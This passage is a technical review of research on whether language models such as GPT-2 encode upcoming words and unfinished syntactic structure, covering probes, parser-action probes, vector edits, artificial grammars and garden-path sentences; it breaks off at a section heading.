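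*Future Lens* compares four ways to predict later tokens from a vector. Two are linear probes: one predicts the later token directly, and the other predicts the final-layer vector from which GPT-J would produce that token. The other two methods insert the vector into GPT-J while it processes an unrelated prompt, then check whether it continues with the expected words, such as "New York". The prompt is either a fixed phrase, such as "Please, tell me something about", or ten artificial token vectors trained to bring out the information.

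| Method | Accuracy two tokens ahead |
|---|---|
| Linear probe for the token | 26.4% |
| Linear probe for the final vector | 20.8% |
| Transplant, fixed prompt | 19.2% |
| Transplant, trained prompt | 51.9% |

These figures are for layer 14 and for vectors at lowercase tokens that begin with a space, which made up 42 percent of the test. Over all tokens, the trained prompt reached a little over 48 percent at its best layer. A bigram model, which uses only counts of adjacent tokens, got 20.1 percent.

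The gap between the linear probes and the trained prompt has two explanations. The information may be in the vector in a form that a linear probe can't extract. The transplant methods also use more than the vector. GPT-J's later layers process it, and the prompt includes the correct intervening token, so GPT-J has to produce "York" from the vector plus the word "New". The linear probes get only the vector, and they beat the bigram counts only modestly.

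The test also favoured predictable text. It included only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and a prediction counted as correct if it matched GPT-J's own later output, even if the original text differed. With the trained prompt, accuracy two tokens ahead was 26 percent where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30 percent, and 95 percent where it was above 90 percent. Accuracy on multi-token names was about the same or slightly lower (44, 42 and 37 percent at two, three and four tokens ahead), so names don't explain the success.

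The trained prompt worked best on the last layer for the next token and on the middle layers for later tokens. A search limited to GPT-2's last layer might therefore miss some upcoming structure. But none of these scores separates grammar from vocabulary, because a correct "York" counts the same as a correct comma. About a sixth of the tokens two places ahead were punctuation.

### Whether "an" depends on the word after it

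The choice between "a" and "an" in English is a natural test of looking two words ahead. A writer needs some idea of the next word's first sound to choose correctly, and a language model must also choose the article before generating that word.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained a linear map from the vector just before an article to the final-layer vector at the article, which the model uses to predict the following word. In late layers, the map's top five predictions included the correct word about 90 percent of the time, but much less often around randomly chosen words. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the figures were 81.8 percent for articles and 45.1 percent for randomly chosen words.

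Kim and Lee kept only cases where the model's top guesses for both the article and the next word were correct, so the 90 percent figure applies to easy cases rather than English in general. The random words went through the same filter, but they are an imperfect comparison because a random content word adds much more information than an article. An article adds so little that the vector before it already contains most of what will determine the next noun. Running the same analysis on "the", which adds equally little information but doesn't depend on the next word's sound, would show how much of the gap comes from the choice between "a" and "an".

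Their stronger evidence comes from changing the vectors. They trained a classifier to separate words that follow "a" from words that follow "an", using only words whose spelling matches their sound. It then correctly classified nearly all the exceptions, such as "hour" and "university" (41 out of 41 in the smaller Llama). The classifier gave them a single direction in word-vector space that corresponds to beginning with a vowel sound. They mapped that direction back to the position before the article and shifted the vector there along it. This made the model switch articles in 84 to 90 percent of cases at the best layers.

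The method also worked in French ("le" or "la" against "l'") and Italian ("un" against "uno"), though with fewer switches (75 and 66 percent). All of these choices depend on how the following word sounds. The results show that a vector can contain usable information about a word two places ahead, but not that it contains a phrase or a clause.

### How far the information reaches

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' study of planning horizons comes closer to syntax, because one of its tasks was an artificial language whose rules nest phrases inside phrases. They trained models of about GPT-2 small's size on it, gave them the first 8 to 24 tokens of a sentence and let them write the rest. From the compressed codes described earlier, they calculated the mutual information between the code A for the prefix and the code B for the final vector at a later token:

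I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

The measure is zero when the codes are independent and grows as one becomes more informative about the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues prefer it to probe accuracy because accuracy can partly reflect what the probe itself has learned. The measure was highest for the first generated token and had fallen to about a fifth of that value by ten tokens later. A larger model, with 0.3 billion parameters, showed the same decline.

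They also trained models to find a route through a network from a start to a goal. In these models, the information didn't fade steadily. On short routes, the prefix shared more information with the second intermediate stop than with the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal. The architecture can therefore carry information forward when the task requires it.

In any language that offers choices, even a perfect predictor is less certain about later words, because each choice opens up further ones. The decline in the artificial language therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model encodes less about later words than it could. To test that, the model's results should be compared with the best possible prediction from the same prefix, which can be calculated from the artificial grammar's rules. The prefix code also summarises every position and nearly every layer, so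 it gives an upper limit on what a single word's vector might contribute, not an estimate.

### Preparation or by-product

A probe can't tell pre-caching, where training prepares information for later words, from breadcrumbs, where the information also helps with the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine therefore changed how the model learns. In ordinary training, the weights change according to

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_{j ≥ i} ∇_i ℓ_j

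where ∇_i ℓ_j describes how the error at position j would respond to a change in the computation at position i. The terms with j > i reward a model for computing something at one word that pays off at a later one. What Wu and colleagues call myopic training drops those terms and keeps only j = i. Later words can still read the earlier vectors through attention, but their errors no longer influence how the model computes those vectors.

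To check that the method can detect pre-caching, they built a task that requires it. The model receives random numbers, and at some steps it must apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and output the sum. A small two-layer network can do this well if it computes each sine in advance, but not if it computes all ten at the step where the sum is due. In one version of the task, the normally trained network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one had an error of 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

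In English, the gap was far smaller for networks of GPT-2 small's design, and it varied with position. The myopic network was slightly better at the beginning of a text, where it could use all its capacity to predict the next word, but fell behind as the text grew longer. At this size, most of the information a vector contains about later words appears to be a by-product of predicting the next one.

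The gap grew with size in the larger models, which came from Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. However, the researchers did not train these models from scratch. They took models that had already been trained normally and continued training them in myopic or ordinary form, so some of the gap may reflect how much a large model has to relearn rather than how much pre-caching it would develop from scratch. The loss also covers every kind of word, so none of these results shows whether the information passed forward is grammatical.

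Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must both cause the model to produce the word and shape the words leading up to it. They point out that a probe could predict much later outputs of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that sequence requires no planning. Similarly, a model might already represent "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", but "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

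Their prompts included "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The Qwen-3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", and the choice of "an" became reliable only at 14 billion. Kim and Lee found forecasting in much smaller models, but they had discarded the cases that those models got wrong. Even the largest GPT-2 has under 1.6 billion parameters, so it would be risky to assume that GPT-2 forecasts later words in this way outside easy contexts.

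The same model can also plan ahead on one task and not on another. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found no sign that Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, chose its rhyme in advance when completing a couplet. In a programming task, however, it wrote a comma partly because an internal feature already represented a "1" that belonged several tokens later. When they suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead.

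### Words or categories

Most of these results are about particular words. Only those from the German word-class probe and the artificial language are about grammar, and the probe tested only the next word. The distinction matters because a vector could encode an upcoming noun either as a set of likely words that happen to be nouns or as an expectation of a noun in general.

Hanna and Ameisen's Spanish examples suggest that the model represents upcoming words, or perhaps their meanings, more than their grammatical properties. To complete "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The marine animal with eight tentacles is"), the model must choose the masculine article "el" before "pulpo" (octopus). The features active at that point responded to the English word "octopus", which has no gender. The model seems to have represented the right animal in advance, but not the gender it needed to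 choose the article. This was one of the less successful tasks, so the example may only show how the model fails.

Kim and Lee's results suggest that a model can anticipate both a specific word and a category of words. Their linear map recovers a specific word, yet a single direction shared by thousands of words controls the choice between "a" and "an". They also inserted 500 invented tokens into a translation task and varied only their position along that direction. The models switched articles accordingly. Because they couldn't have memorised articles for invented words, they had learned a category, though one based on sound.

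Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) examined GPT-2 small's layers more directly in *Surprisal is Not a Theory*. They applied the model's final prediction step to the vectors of every layer for 2,398 sentence beginnings and checked how many of the top ten guesses were in a list of English words. In GPT-2, the share of English words stayed fairly high throughout, apart from a dip just before the output. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the early guesses were mostly strings of symbols and became words only in later layers.

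Buxó-Lugo and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Easter Island that breaks off after "suffering from the effects of". At layer 9, GPT-2's top ten guesses included the determiners "the", "a", "an", "this", "its", "their" and "all". The researchers take such lists as evidence that these layers mainly encode very frequent individual words. But determiners begin noun phrases, so the list would look much the same if the layer encoded the start of a noun phrase. The method can't distinguish these two possibilities, because it turns every vector into a ranking of tokens, and no token stands for a grammatical category.

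To test whether GPT-2's final-layer vectors contain information about the next word's class beyond what its word predictions express, a researcher could add up the model's probabilities for all nouns and compare the total with a probe's estimate that the next word is a noun. The vectors contain this extra information if the probe predicts the class better on unseen text, after a correction for any bias in GPT-2's probabilities. Sentences where the class is nearly certain but the word is hard to predict, as after "she handed him a very", would be the most useful.

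## Recovering the unfinished parse from the vectors

Expecting a noun is only a small part of a parse state. After "the dog bit the", the parse state also includes the facts that "bit" already has its subject and that "the" still needs a noun. To test whether word vectors contain this kind of information, researchers first developed a probe for finished sentences and then adapted it to unfinished ones.

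### Trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether words that are close in a dependency tree also have vectors that are close together. They didn't expect this to hold for whole vectors, which carry a lot of information besides syntax. Their structural probe therefore learns a matrix B that picks out part of each vector's information, and measures the squared distance between words i and j there:

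d(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Training adjusts B to make these squared distances as close as possible to the number of links between the words, across all pairs of words in the training sentences. The same B is used for every sentence.

For "the dog bit the vet", a perfect B could give each of the four links its own axis:

| Word | Vector after applying B |
|---|---|
| bit | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
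| first "the" | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| vet | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| second "the" | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The difference between the vectors for the two instances of "the" is (1, 1, −1, −1). The squares of its entries add up to 4, the number of links between the two words. For "bit" and "vet", which are one link apart, the sum is 1.

To turn the distances back into a tree, the researcher finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Distance in the tree can be very different from distance in the text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a companion article on the method, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In this sentence, "store" comes right before "was" but is four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is only one link away.

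Hewitt and Manning trained the probe on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences with syntax trees annotated by hand. With vectors from the seventh layer of the smaller BERT model, the probe recovered 79.8 percent of the links in new sentences, and the distances it predicted between words had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the true distances. Linking every word to its neighbour recovers 48.9 percent of the links. Vectors from a network with random weights gave 59.8 percent and a correlation of 0.73, so the correlation of 0.85 should be compared with 0.73 rather than with zero.

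Most research of this kind has used models like BERT, which read in both directions. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles from before August 2025 on syntax in language models. Of these, 59 percent studied only bidirectional models, 28 percent only left-to-right models such as GPT-2, and 13 percent both, although left-to-right models have dominated in later years. Among the 147 studies that used probes, 85 percent reported recovering syntactic information, but Graichen and colleagues warn that this figure may partly reflect a bias towards publishing positive results. Recovering syntax from a bidirectional model is also not evidence of anticipation, because the model has already read the later words.

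### Why a good score on GPT-2 isn't anticipation

Eisape and colleagues ran the structural probe on GPT-2. With GPT-2 XL, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with tree distances, the same as with the much smaller BERT-base. They found this surprising because a GPT-2 vector can't change once later words arrive, and later words often determine the tree.

Later words can change the probe's tree because they have vectors too. When GPT-2 reads "even though the band left the party", the tree links "party" to "left" as its object. If the next word is "went", that link is wrong. The distance between "left" and "party" stays the same, but the vector for "went" falls between them. Suppose "left" and "party" are 1.5 apart, and "went" is 1.2 from "left" and 1.1 from "party". The spanning tree keeps the two shorter links and drops the one between "left" and "party", which gives the correct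 structure.

The probe can therefore recover a finished tree even if no word's vector contains anything about later words. It also can't describe an unfinished sentence properly. A spanning tree connects every word to the others, so it can't show that "the" still needs a noun. And the probe gives a single tree, while a reader of an ambiguous beginning might consider two.

### A parser that can wait

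To allow for unfinished structure, Eisape and colleagues used a parser with a stack, a list of words that it hasn't yet attached to a head. The stack starts with an artificial item, ROOT. At each step, the parser takes one of three actions:

- GEN moves on to the next word and puts it on top of the stack.
- LEFT-ARC makes the top word the head of the word below it, and removes the word below.
- RIGHT-ARC makes the word below the head of the top word, and removes the top word.

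A removed word stays in the tree with everything attached to it, but can't take any more dependents. For "the dog bit the vet", leaving out the full stop, the actions are:

| Word added by GEN | Actions before the next word | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| the | none | ROOT, the |
| dog | LEFT-ARC ("dog" takes "the") | ROOT, dog |
| bit | LEFT-ARC ("bit" takes "dog") | ROOT, bit |
| the | none | ROOT, bit, the |
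| vet | LEFT-ARC ("vet" takes "the"), then RIGHT-ARC ("bit" takes "vet") | ROOT, bit |
| (end) | RIGHT-ARC (ROOT takes "bit") | ROOT |

The stack and the links made so far form a parse state. Unlike a count of open nodes, this state doesn't include predicted phrases. After "bit", for instance, the stack doesn't show whether an object is coming. Only the probability of each action carries information about upcoming structure.

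"The dog bit the vet" and "the dog bit the vet who treated it" are identical up to "vet". At that point in the shorter sentence, the parser should attach "vet" to "bit". In the longer one it has to wait, because attaching "vet" would take it off the stack and leave "who treated it" with nothing to attach to. The correct action depends on later words, so a probe that sees only the prefix can at best estimate how likely it is that later words will attach to "vet".

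Eisape and colleagues' probes therefore only partly test anticipation. Once the parser has reached "bit", attaching "dog" as the subject requires little anticipation, and an overall score mixes such decisions with the uncertain ones. Next-word prediction helps the probe a lot even with the uncertain ones. If GPT-2 predicts a full stop after "vet", attaching is probably right, and if it predicts "who", waiting is right. A much better measure would score only the decisions that depend on later words and compare the result with what GPT-2's own next-word probabilities imply.

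### Three probes for the parser's actions

Eisape and colleagues built three probes that give each action a probability. The geometric action probe (GAP) keeps the distance idea. If δ is the distance between the top two words on the stack, then

P(GEN) = σ((δ − τ) / β)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, τ is a threshold and β controls how sharp the threshold is. Words that are far apart probably have no link between them, so the parser should move on. If it does link them, the word that appears to be deeper in the tree is more likely to become the dependent.

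The MLP action probe (MAP) drops the assumption that distance matters and gives the two vectors to a small neural network:

P(a) ∝ exp(e_a · MLP([h₁, h₂]) + b_a)

Training sets the network's weights and a vector e_a and an offset b_a for each action. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) later applied the same probe to the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters.

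The list of actions so far determines which earlier words the no-stack action probe (NAP) attends to, and the probe can draw on the vectors of the whole prefix.

Eisape and colleagues trained the probes on the correct action sequences for the Penn Treebank, leaving out sentences whose dependency links cross, which this parser can't handle. They used vectors from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, but trained NAP only on the small model to save computing power. To parse a new sentence, they kept up to ten candidate structures after each word and extended all of them.

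They scored the probes on how much probability each gave to the correct actions and on the share of words each attached to the right head. They plotted the scores but didn't list the numbers. MAP beat GAP on both measures. NAP was best at predicting actions but attached fewer words correctly than MAP.

Eisape and colleagues take MAP's success as a sign that GPT-2 has learned something like a stack. The parsing scores don't establish this, because the stack is part of the probe. The researchers' software keeps track of which words are still waiting to be connected to others, and GPT-2's vectors only have to indicate whether two words belong together. NAP's lower score may mean that keeping a stack helps a probe parse, which is likely true whatever GPT-2 does internally.

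MAP's design also limits what it can detect. The top two items on the stack are "bit" and ROOT both when "bit" has just taken its subject and after it has also taken its object. Their vectors are the same both times, because GPT-2 computed the vector for "bit" before it reached "the vet". MAP therefore has to give the actions the same probabilities, even though an object is still to come only in the first case. NAP uses the whole prefix, which may be one reason it predicted the actions better.

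### Where "the party" attaches

The researchers then checked whether the probes agree with GPT-2's own predictions on sentence openings like "even though the band left the party". They wrote four kinds of continuation. The first ("went on") fits only the reading where "the party" is the subject of the main clause, and the second fits only the reading where it is the object of "left". The third ("that was raging") fits both readings, and the fourth, a full stop, fits neither.

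Replacing "performed" with "left" raised the surprisal of "went on" in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. A parser would show the same effect, since only "left" makes the beginning ambiguous. But the surprisal of the continuation that requires an object didn't change. If GPT-2 had ruled out the object reading after "performed", as a parser would, that continuation should have been much more surprising there.

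As expected, MAP assigned a lower probability to attaching "party" to the verb after "performed", and so favoured the reading in which "party" is the subject of the main clause. The probe had only vectors from the prefix at that point, so its choice does concern upcoming structure. However, one of the two vectors MAP receives is the verb's own. Even a static vector for "performed" probably contains information about which objects the verb takes, so MAP could produce this result even if GPT-2 had not computed the sentence's structure. Repeating the test with static vectors would show how much GPT-2's processing adds.

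Another comparison used whole sentences. All three probes assigned each structure a lower probability when the rest of the sentence contradicted it, and the effect was largest for MAP. This fits the structural probe's result with "went", but here too the correction could have come from the later words.

### Editing the vectors

The editing experiment is stronger evidence, because it tests whether GPT-2 uses what MAP detects. Eisape and colleagues changed the vectors of the prefix in small steps, each time in the direction that most increased the probability of a chosen structure according to the probe:

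ĥ = h + ε · ∇P(a | h)

Here a is the series of parser actions for that structure, ε is a small step size, and the gradient ∇P shows how the probability changes with each entry of the vector. They let GPT-2 continue from the edited vectors and measured the surprisal of the continuations. They did this for both readings at every layer, using separate versions of the probes trained with 40 percent of the vector entries randomly switched off, which had made the edits more effective.

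Edits guided by MAP had the predicted effect in both models, and the effect was significant at several layers. Pushing the vectors towards the reading in which "the party" is the subject made "went on" more likely, and pushing them the other way made the continuation that needs an object more likely. Because the edits came before the continuation, this is evidence that GPT-2's predictions about the coming clause depend on information in the prefix vectors. Edits guided by GAP and NAP did not change the predictions as expected, even though both probes could decode syntactic information from the vectors.

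The largest effect was at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, but its size is unclear. Eisape and colleagues report that continuations with "the party" as subject became about 8 times as likely on average, an increase they also give as 3 nats. A nat is a unit of surprisal based on the natural logarithm, so 3 nats would be a factor of e³, or about 20. A factor of 8 is 3 bits. The simplest explanation is that they wrote "nats" where they meant "bits", but the factor of 8 could be wrong instead.

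They also caution that the effects of their edits are "small in absolute terms". A continuation can become eight times as likely and still be very unlikely. The effects on the two control continuations, one that fits both readings and one that fits neither, were harder to interpret. The edits may therefore have changed something broader than the attachment of "the party", such as the kinds of object that GPT-2 predicts after "left". Other interventions, discussed below, are designed to isolate the syntax more carefully.

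### Artificial grammars

Researchers can't be sure what the correct parse state is in English, since linguists disagree about the trees and many prefixes are ambiguous. They can avoid this problem by using an artificial language, because they write the grammar themselves and so know the structure of every string. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks with GPT-2 small's design from scratch on several such languages.

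In the main set of grammars, a string starts from a single symbol, and each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the level below, down to a seventh level. Only the bottom level is given to the network. In the hardest of these languages, that level has only three distinct symbols, and strings are typically 190 to 360 symbols long. With so few symbols, short stretches are highly ambiguous. In one example grammar, "3 3" is a complete phrase of one type but also the beginning of "3 3 1", a phrase of another type. After "3 3", the network has much the same problem as the parser after "vet", since the phrase may be complete or may need more.

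Given the first 50 symbols of a new string, the networks could usually complete it grammatically. Allen-Zhu and Li then used a linear probe to predict, for each symbol, the type of phrase it belongs to at each level. These are the results for the hardest grammar:

| Level of the phrase | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the symbols | 100% | 71.3% |
| Next level up | 97.6% | 49.9% |
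| Middle | 94.3% | 44.6% |
| Next level up | 88.4% | 59.1% |
| Just below the top | 85.9% | 68.6% |

The trained network clearly encodes the grammar's phrases, although the training data never included them. But for each symbol, the probe combined vectors from the whole string, including later positions. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that the probe must use later vectors because, at the start of a phrase, the string so far often doesn't determine the phrase's type, so no probe could recover it from the earlier vectors alone.

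Allen-Zhu and Li therefore ran another test that used only the vector at a symbol or, in a looser version, that vector and its neighbors. This was enough to detect that a phrase had ended, which is the artificial counterpart of deciding whether to attach "vet", and to identify the phrase accurately at that point. Only the single-vector version tests anticipation, because the vector at the next position already reflects the next symbol. They write that the network can detect when a phrase has ended, "possibly peeking one more to its right". Accuracy at detecting phrase ends is also easy to overrate, because large phrases end so rarely. When the test used vectors from the whole string, an untrained network scored 99.4 percent at the level just below the top, and the trained one scored 99.7.

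The networks' attention suggests how they keep track of unfinished structure. After correcting for a general preference for certain distances, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a symbol at the end of a phrase attends most strongly to the nearest earlier phrase ends. They compare this to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing and combining the answers to smaller ones. If the network works this way, the parse state is spread over many earlier positions, and a probe that reads only one vector could miss structure the network can still access.

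It isn't clear how much of this applies to the GPT-2 that OpenAI trained on English. Allen-Zhu and Li designed their grammars to be hard, and found that networks of GPT-2's type with only about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank with good accuracy. English phrases are shorter than those in the designed grammars, and the classes of neighbouring words often reveal what kind of phrase they form. GPT-2 may therefore need simpler rules for English than the networks trained on the designed grammars needed.

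### Structure that dependency trees leave out

All the probes for English described so far are trained on dependency trees, so they target only the distinctions those trees contain. Recent studies have looked for finer distinctions by comparing sentences that have the same dependency tree but different structures in generative syntax, the tradition that began with Noam Chomsky.

Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, used pairs such as "They wanted to annoy him" and "They seemed to annoy him". In the first sentence "they" are the people who want something, while in the second "they" belongs in meaning only to "annoy". Many linguists conclude that the clause after "wanted" is larger than the one after "seemed", with an extra layer of structure and a silent subject of its own. If word vectors reflect this, the structural probe should place "they" and "annoy"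 further apart in the "wanted" sentence, even though the two words are two dependency links apart in both.

Kennedy tested 33,120 sentences on eight models, including GPT-2 small and medium. The average distance between the subject and the second verb was 2.04 after verbs like "wanted" and 1.82 after verbs like "seemed". The distance between the second verb and its object was 1.50 in both cases, as it should be. The difference in subject-verb distance was significant in GPT-2 small but not in GPT-2 medium, for no obvious reason. The distance from the subject to "to" should also have differed, but the difference wasn't significant in six of the eight models, including both GPT-2s. Kennedy has no firm explanation but suggests that vectors for words with as little meaning as "to" may encode structure differently. Since there were only six verbs of each type, the results could also reflect the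 verbs' meanings, and Kennedy accepts that syntax and meaning are hard to separate here.

In GPT-2, the vector for "they" is identical in both sentences because the word comes before the verb. The difference must therefore come entirely from the vectors of the later words. Kennedy's result concerns the structure GPT-2 has built by the time it reaches "annoy", not its earlier predictions.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, tested 13 newer left-to-right models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on questions like these:

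- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In each question, the pronoun and the last verb are one dependency link apart. Compared with the "see" question, the probe placed them further apart in the "expect" question and closer together in the "think" question. This held in most layers of all 13 models, but the effects were modest, around 5 to 20 percent of the baseline distance. The extra word "to" could explain the larger distance but not the smaller one, since "he" and "ate" are adjacent, as are "him" and "eat" in the "see" question. The difference between the two clause types remained when Chen and Chin used "expect" for both, as in "What did she expect he ate?"

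Chen and Chin explain the pattern with Chomsky's theory of phases, which are chunks of a sentence that become closed to most further operations once complete. On their account, a phase boundary between two words pushes their vectors apart, and a phase that contains both words pulls them together. Both effects apply in the "think" question, and the theory alone doesn't predict which is stronger, so Chen and Chin have to assume that the pull is. The reversal is a solid finding, but it supports phase theory less strongly than they suggest.

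Agreement between "he" and "ate" could also draw those two words together. To rule this out, Chen and Chin left the text unchanged and replaced only the model's internal vector for the main verb. For example, they replaced the vector for "expect" with the one for "think". This should bring the pronoun and the last verb closer together and move "what" further from the pronoun, and the reverse swap should do the opposite. All four changes were in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. Swapping verbs that take the same kind of clause had no consistent effect.

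This experiment comes closer to testing for upcoming structure than the comparisons of distances do, because the verb comes before the clause. The verb's vector must contain some information about the kind of clause it takes, and that information affects how the models encode the clause's words. But Chen and Chin measured the distances only after the models had processed those words, and they leave open whether the models use the information to predict them.

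## Ambiguous sentences and the comparison with human readers

Psychologists can't observe a reader's parse state directly, so they infer it from behaviour. If people slow down at a word that rules out one analysis of a sentence, they had probably been favouring that analysis. Researchers apply the same reasoning to language models, using surprisal in place of reading time. The method needs no probe or annotated trees, and Eisape and colleagues used it on "even though the band left the party" to check their probes. It also allows a direct comparison with people, but surprisal matches human reading times poorly.

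### From word probabilities to structural expectations

Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, explain how the probability of a word can reveal an expectation about structure. Their example is "The old man the walls", a grammatical sentence in which "man" is a verb. Call this analysis X. After "the old man", the words "the walls" are plausible only if X is correct, so

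P(the walls | prefix) ≈ P(the walls | X, prefix) · P(X | prefix)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

surprisal(the walls) ≈ −log₂ P(the walls | X, prefix) − log₂ P(X | prefix)

Replacing "man" with "manned" makes X practically certain. The first term hardly changes, because "the walls" is about as likely after either verb, so the difference in surprisal between the two sentences comes almost entirely from the second term. If "the walls" has 3 more bits of surprisal after "man" than after "manned", the model's predictions imply a probability of about 1/8 for X.

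Researchers only infer this probability from GPT-2's predictions, and GPT-2 could make the same predictions without any vector that represents X itself. One pair of sentences is also weak evidence, so researchers usually write 20 to 40 sets and check how consistently the difference appears.

### Clauses still to come

Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, tested whether a subordinate clause leads a model to predict a main clause. They wrote 23 sentences such as "As the doctor studied the textbook, the nurse walked into the office", and made further versions by removing "as", the second clause, or both. If a model keeps track of "as", including the word should lower the surprisal of the second clause and raise the surprisal of a full stop after "textbook", where the sentence would be unfinished.

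They tested four models, none of which was GPT-2. Three were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. These were trained on about 800 million, 90 million and 1 million tokens of text. The fourth was a recurrent neural network grammar (RNNG), which builds an explicit phrase-structure tree as it predicts words. It was trained on the same million tokens as the smallest LSTM, with the trees included.

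In all four models, "as" lowered the surprisal of the second clause. Only the RNNG and the LSTM trained on 90 million tokens also gave significantly higher surprisal to a full stop in place of that clause. The other two treated a main clause as more likely after "as", but not as required. One of these was the LSTM with the most training data, so more data doesn't guarantee success. The 90-million-token LSTM's expectation of a main clause weakened as Futrell and colleagues added longer and more complex modifiers to the subordinate clause.

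Wilcox and colleagues ran the same kind of test on GPT-2. After a word like "as", the second clause had lower surprisal in every sentence set, and the full stop had higher surprisal in 95.7 percent of them, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. These scores count only the direction of the difference, so a model could score perfectly and still give the full stop far too much probability.

They also tested sentences with two unfinished clauses, such as "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated". The verbs have to come in the reverse order of their subjects, and in 85.7 percent of the sets GPT-2 gave lower surprisal to the correct order, "painted deteriorated", than to "deteriorated painted". This result is consistent with a stack, but a rule that pairs the next verb with the nearest suitable noun could produce much of it too.

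A question word can also signal that a later phrase will be missing. In "I remember what the nurse should administer", the object of "administer" must be omitted because "what" already stands for it. GPT-2 gave "to the patient" lower surprisal after "what" than after "that" in 95.8 percent of the sets, and gave an extra object such as "the new medicine" higher surprisal after "what" in all of them. It failed on a rarer pattern in which one question word accounts for two missing phrases, as in "I know who the nurse admitted after she inspected yesterday".

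### Verbs that mislead

In a garden-path sentence, the first words suggest a structure that later words rule out. Futrell and colleagues used 32 sets based on sentences like "When the dog scratched the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle". "The vet" looks like the object of "scratched" until "took off" shows that it is the subject of the main clause. A comma after "scratched" removes the ambiguity, so the garden-path effect is the surprisal of "took off" without the comma minus its surprisal with the comma.

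They then replaced "scratched" with "struggled", which can't take an object, so the missing comma should matter much less. All four models showed the basic effect, but it was significantly smaller after "struggled" only in the two larger LSTMs. The RNNG builds explicit trees but did not show this reduction, probably because a million tokens is too little text to learn which verbs take objects.

Another 29 sets used sentences like "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet". This means somebody brought the woman the sandwich, but "brought" looks like the main verb. Adding "who was" before "brought" makes the meaning clear. Leaving out "who was" raised the surprisal of "tripped" by 3.6 bits in the 90-million-token LSTM, 2.8 in the RNNG, 1.9 in the largest LSTM and 0.3 in the smallest. By the calculation above, 3.6 bits means the correct analysis was about a twelfth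 as probable as with "who was".

The effect should disappear if "given" replaces "brought", because "given" can't be a main verb on its own. In three of the models, the effect shrank but remained significant. Wilcox and colleagues found that some of the effect also remained in GPT-2 and in people who read by repeatedly choosing the correct next word from two options. People may misread "the woman given" as "the woman gave". It isn't clear whether GPT-2 does anything comparable.

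The 90-million-token LSTM's garden-path effect shrank as the ambiguous stretch became longer, as if information about the earlier verb were fading. But in people the effect grows with length, perhaps because readers find an analysis harder to give up the longer they have held it.

### Distances between vectors

Surprisal depends on which word actually comes next, so it can miss a misreading that the next word happens not to expose. Jurayj, Rudman and Eickhoff (2022), in *Garden Path Traversal in GPT-2*, looked instead at the vectors from which GPT-2 computes its predictions. They paired each word of a garden-path sentence with the same word in a version made clear by a comma, "that" or "who was", and measured how far apart the two vectors were:

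d(h, h′) = Σ |h_k − h′_k|, over all entries k

This is the Manhattan distance, which they preferred because a few extreme entries in GPT-2's vectors can dominate other measures. They also computed cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the vectors. They described their dataset, which had 83 base sentences, as the largest collection of garden-path sentences at the time.

One of them begins "The captive walked into the dark cave lit by torches tried to escape". At "tried", the reader learns that somebody walked the captive into the cave. The vectors of the two versions were far apart just before "tried", and surprisal at "tried" differed too. The vectors also moved apart earlier, at "cave", just before "lit". "Lit" could have been the main verb, as in "lit the torches", which would also have been a garden path. Surprisal at "lit" showed no such effect because the word fitted the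 description of the cave. Jurayj and colleagues give two similar examples, with "filled" and "littered".

They conclude that the vectors reflect ambiguity that surprisal does not reflect. This is true of the surprisal of a single word, but GPT-2 computes the probabilities of all possible next words from these same vectors. A difference at "cave" could therefore also show up in the probabilities of words that didn't occur. Comparing the full set of next-word probabilities would be a fairer test of whether the distance captures anything beyond them.

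The added words can also change the vectors for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. To control for this, Jurayj and colleagues repeated the comparison with unambiguous verbs, such as "taken" in place of "walked", and found smaller distances. But the distance between two vectors doesn't show what differs between them. Jurayj and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how sensitive these measures are to meaning and to other kinds of syntax.

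### How much readers slow down

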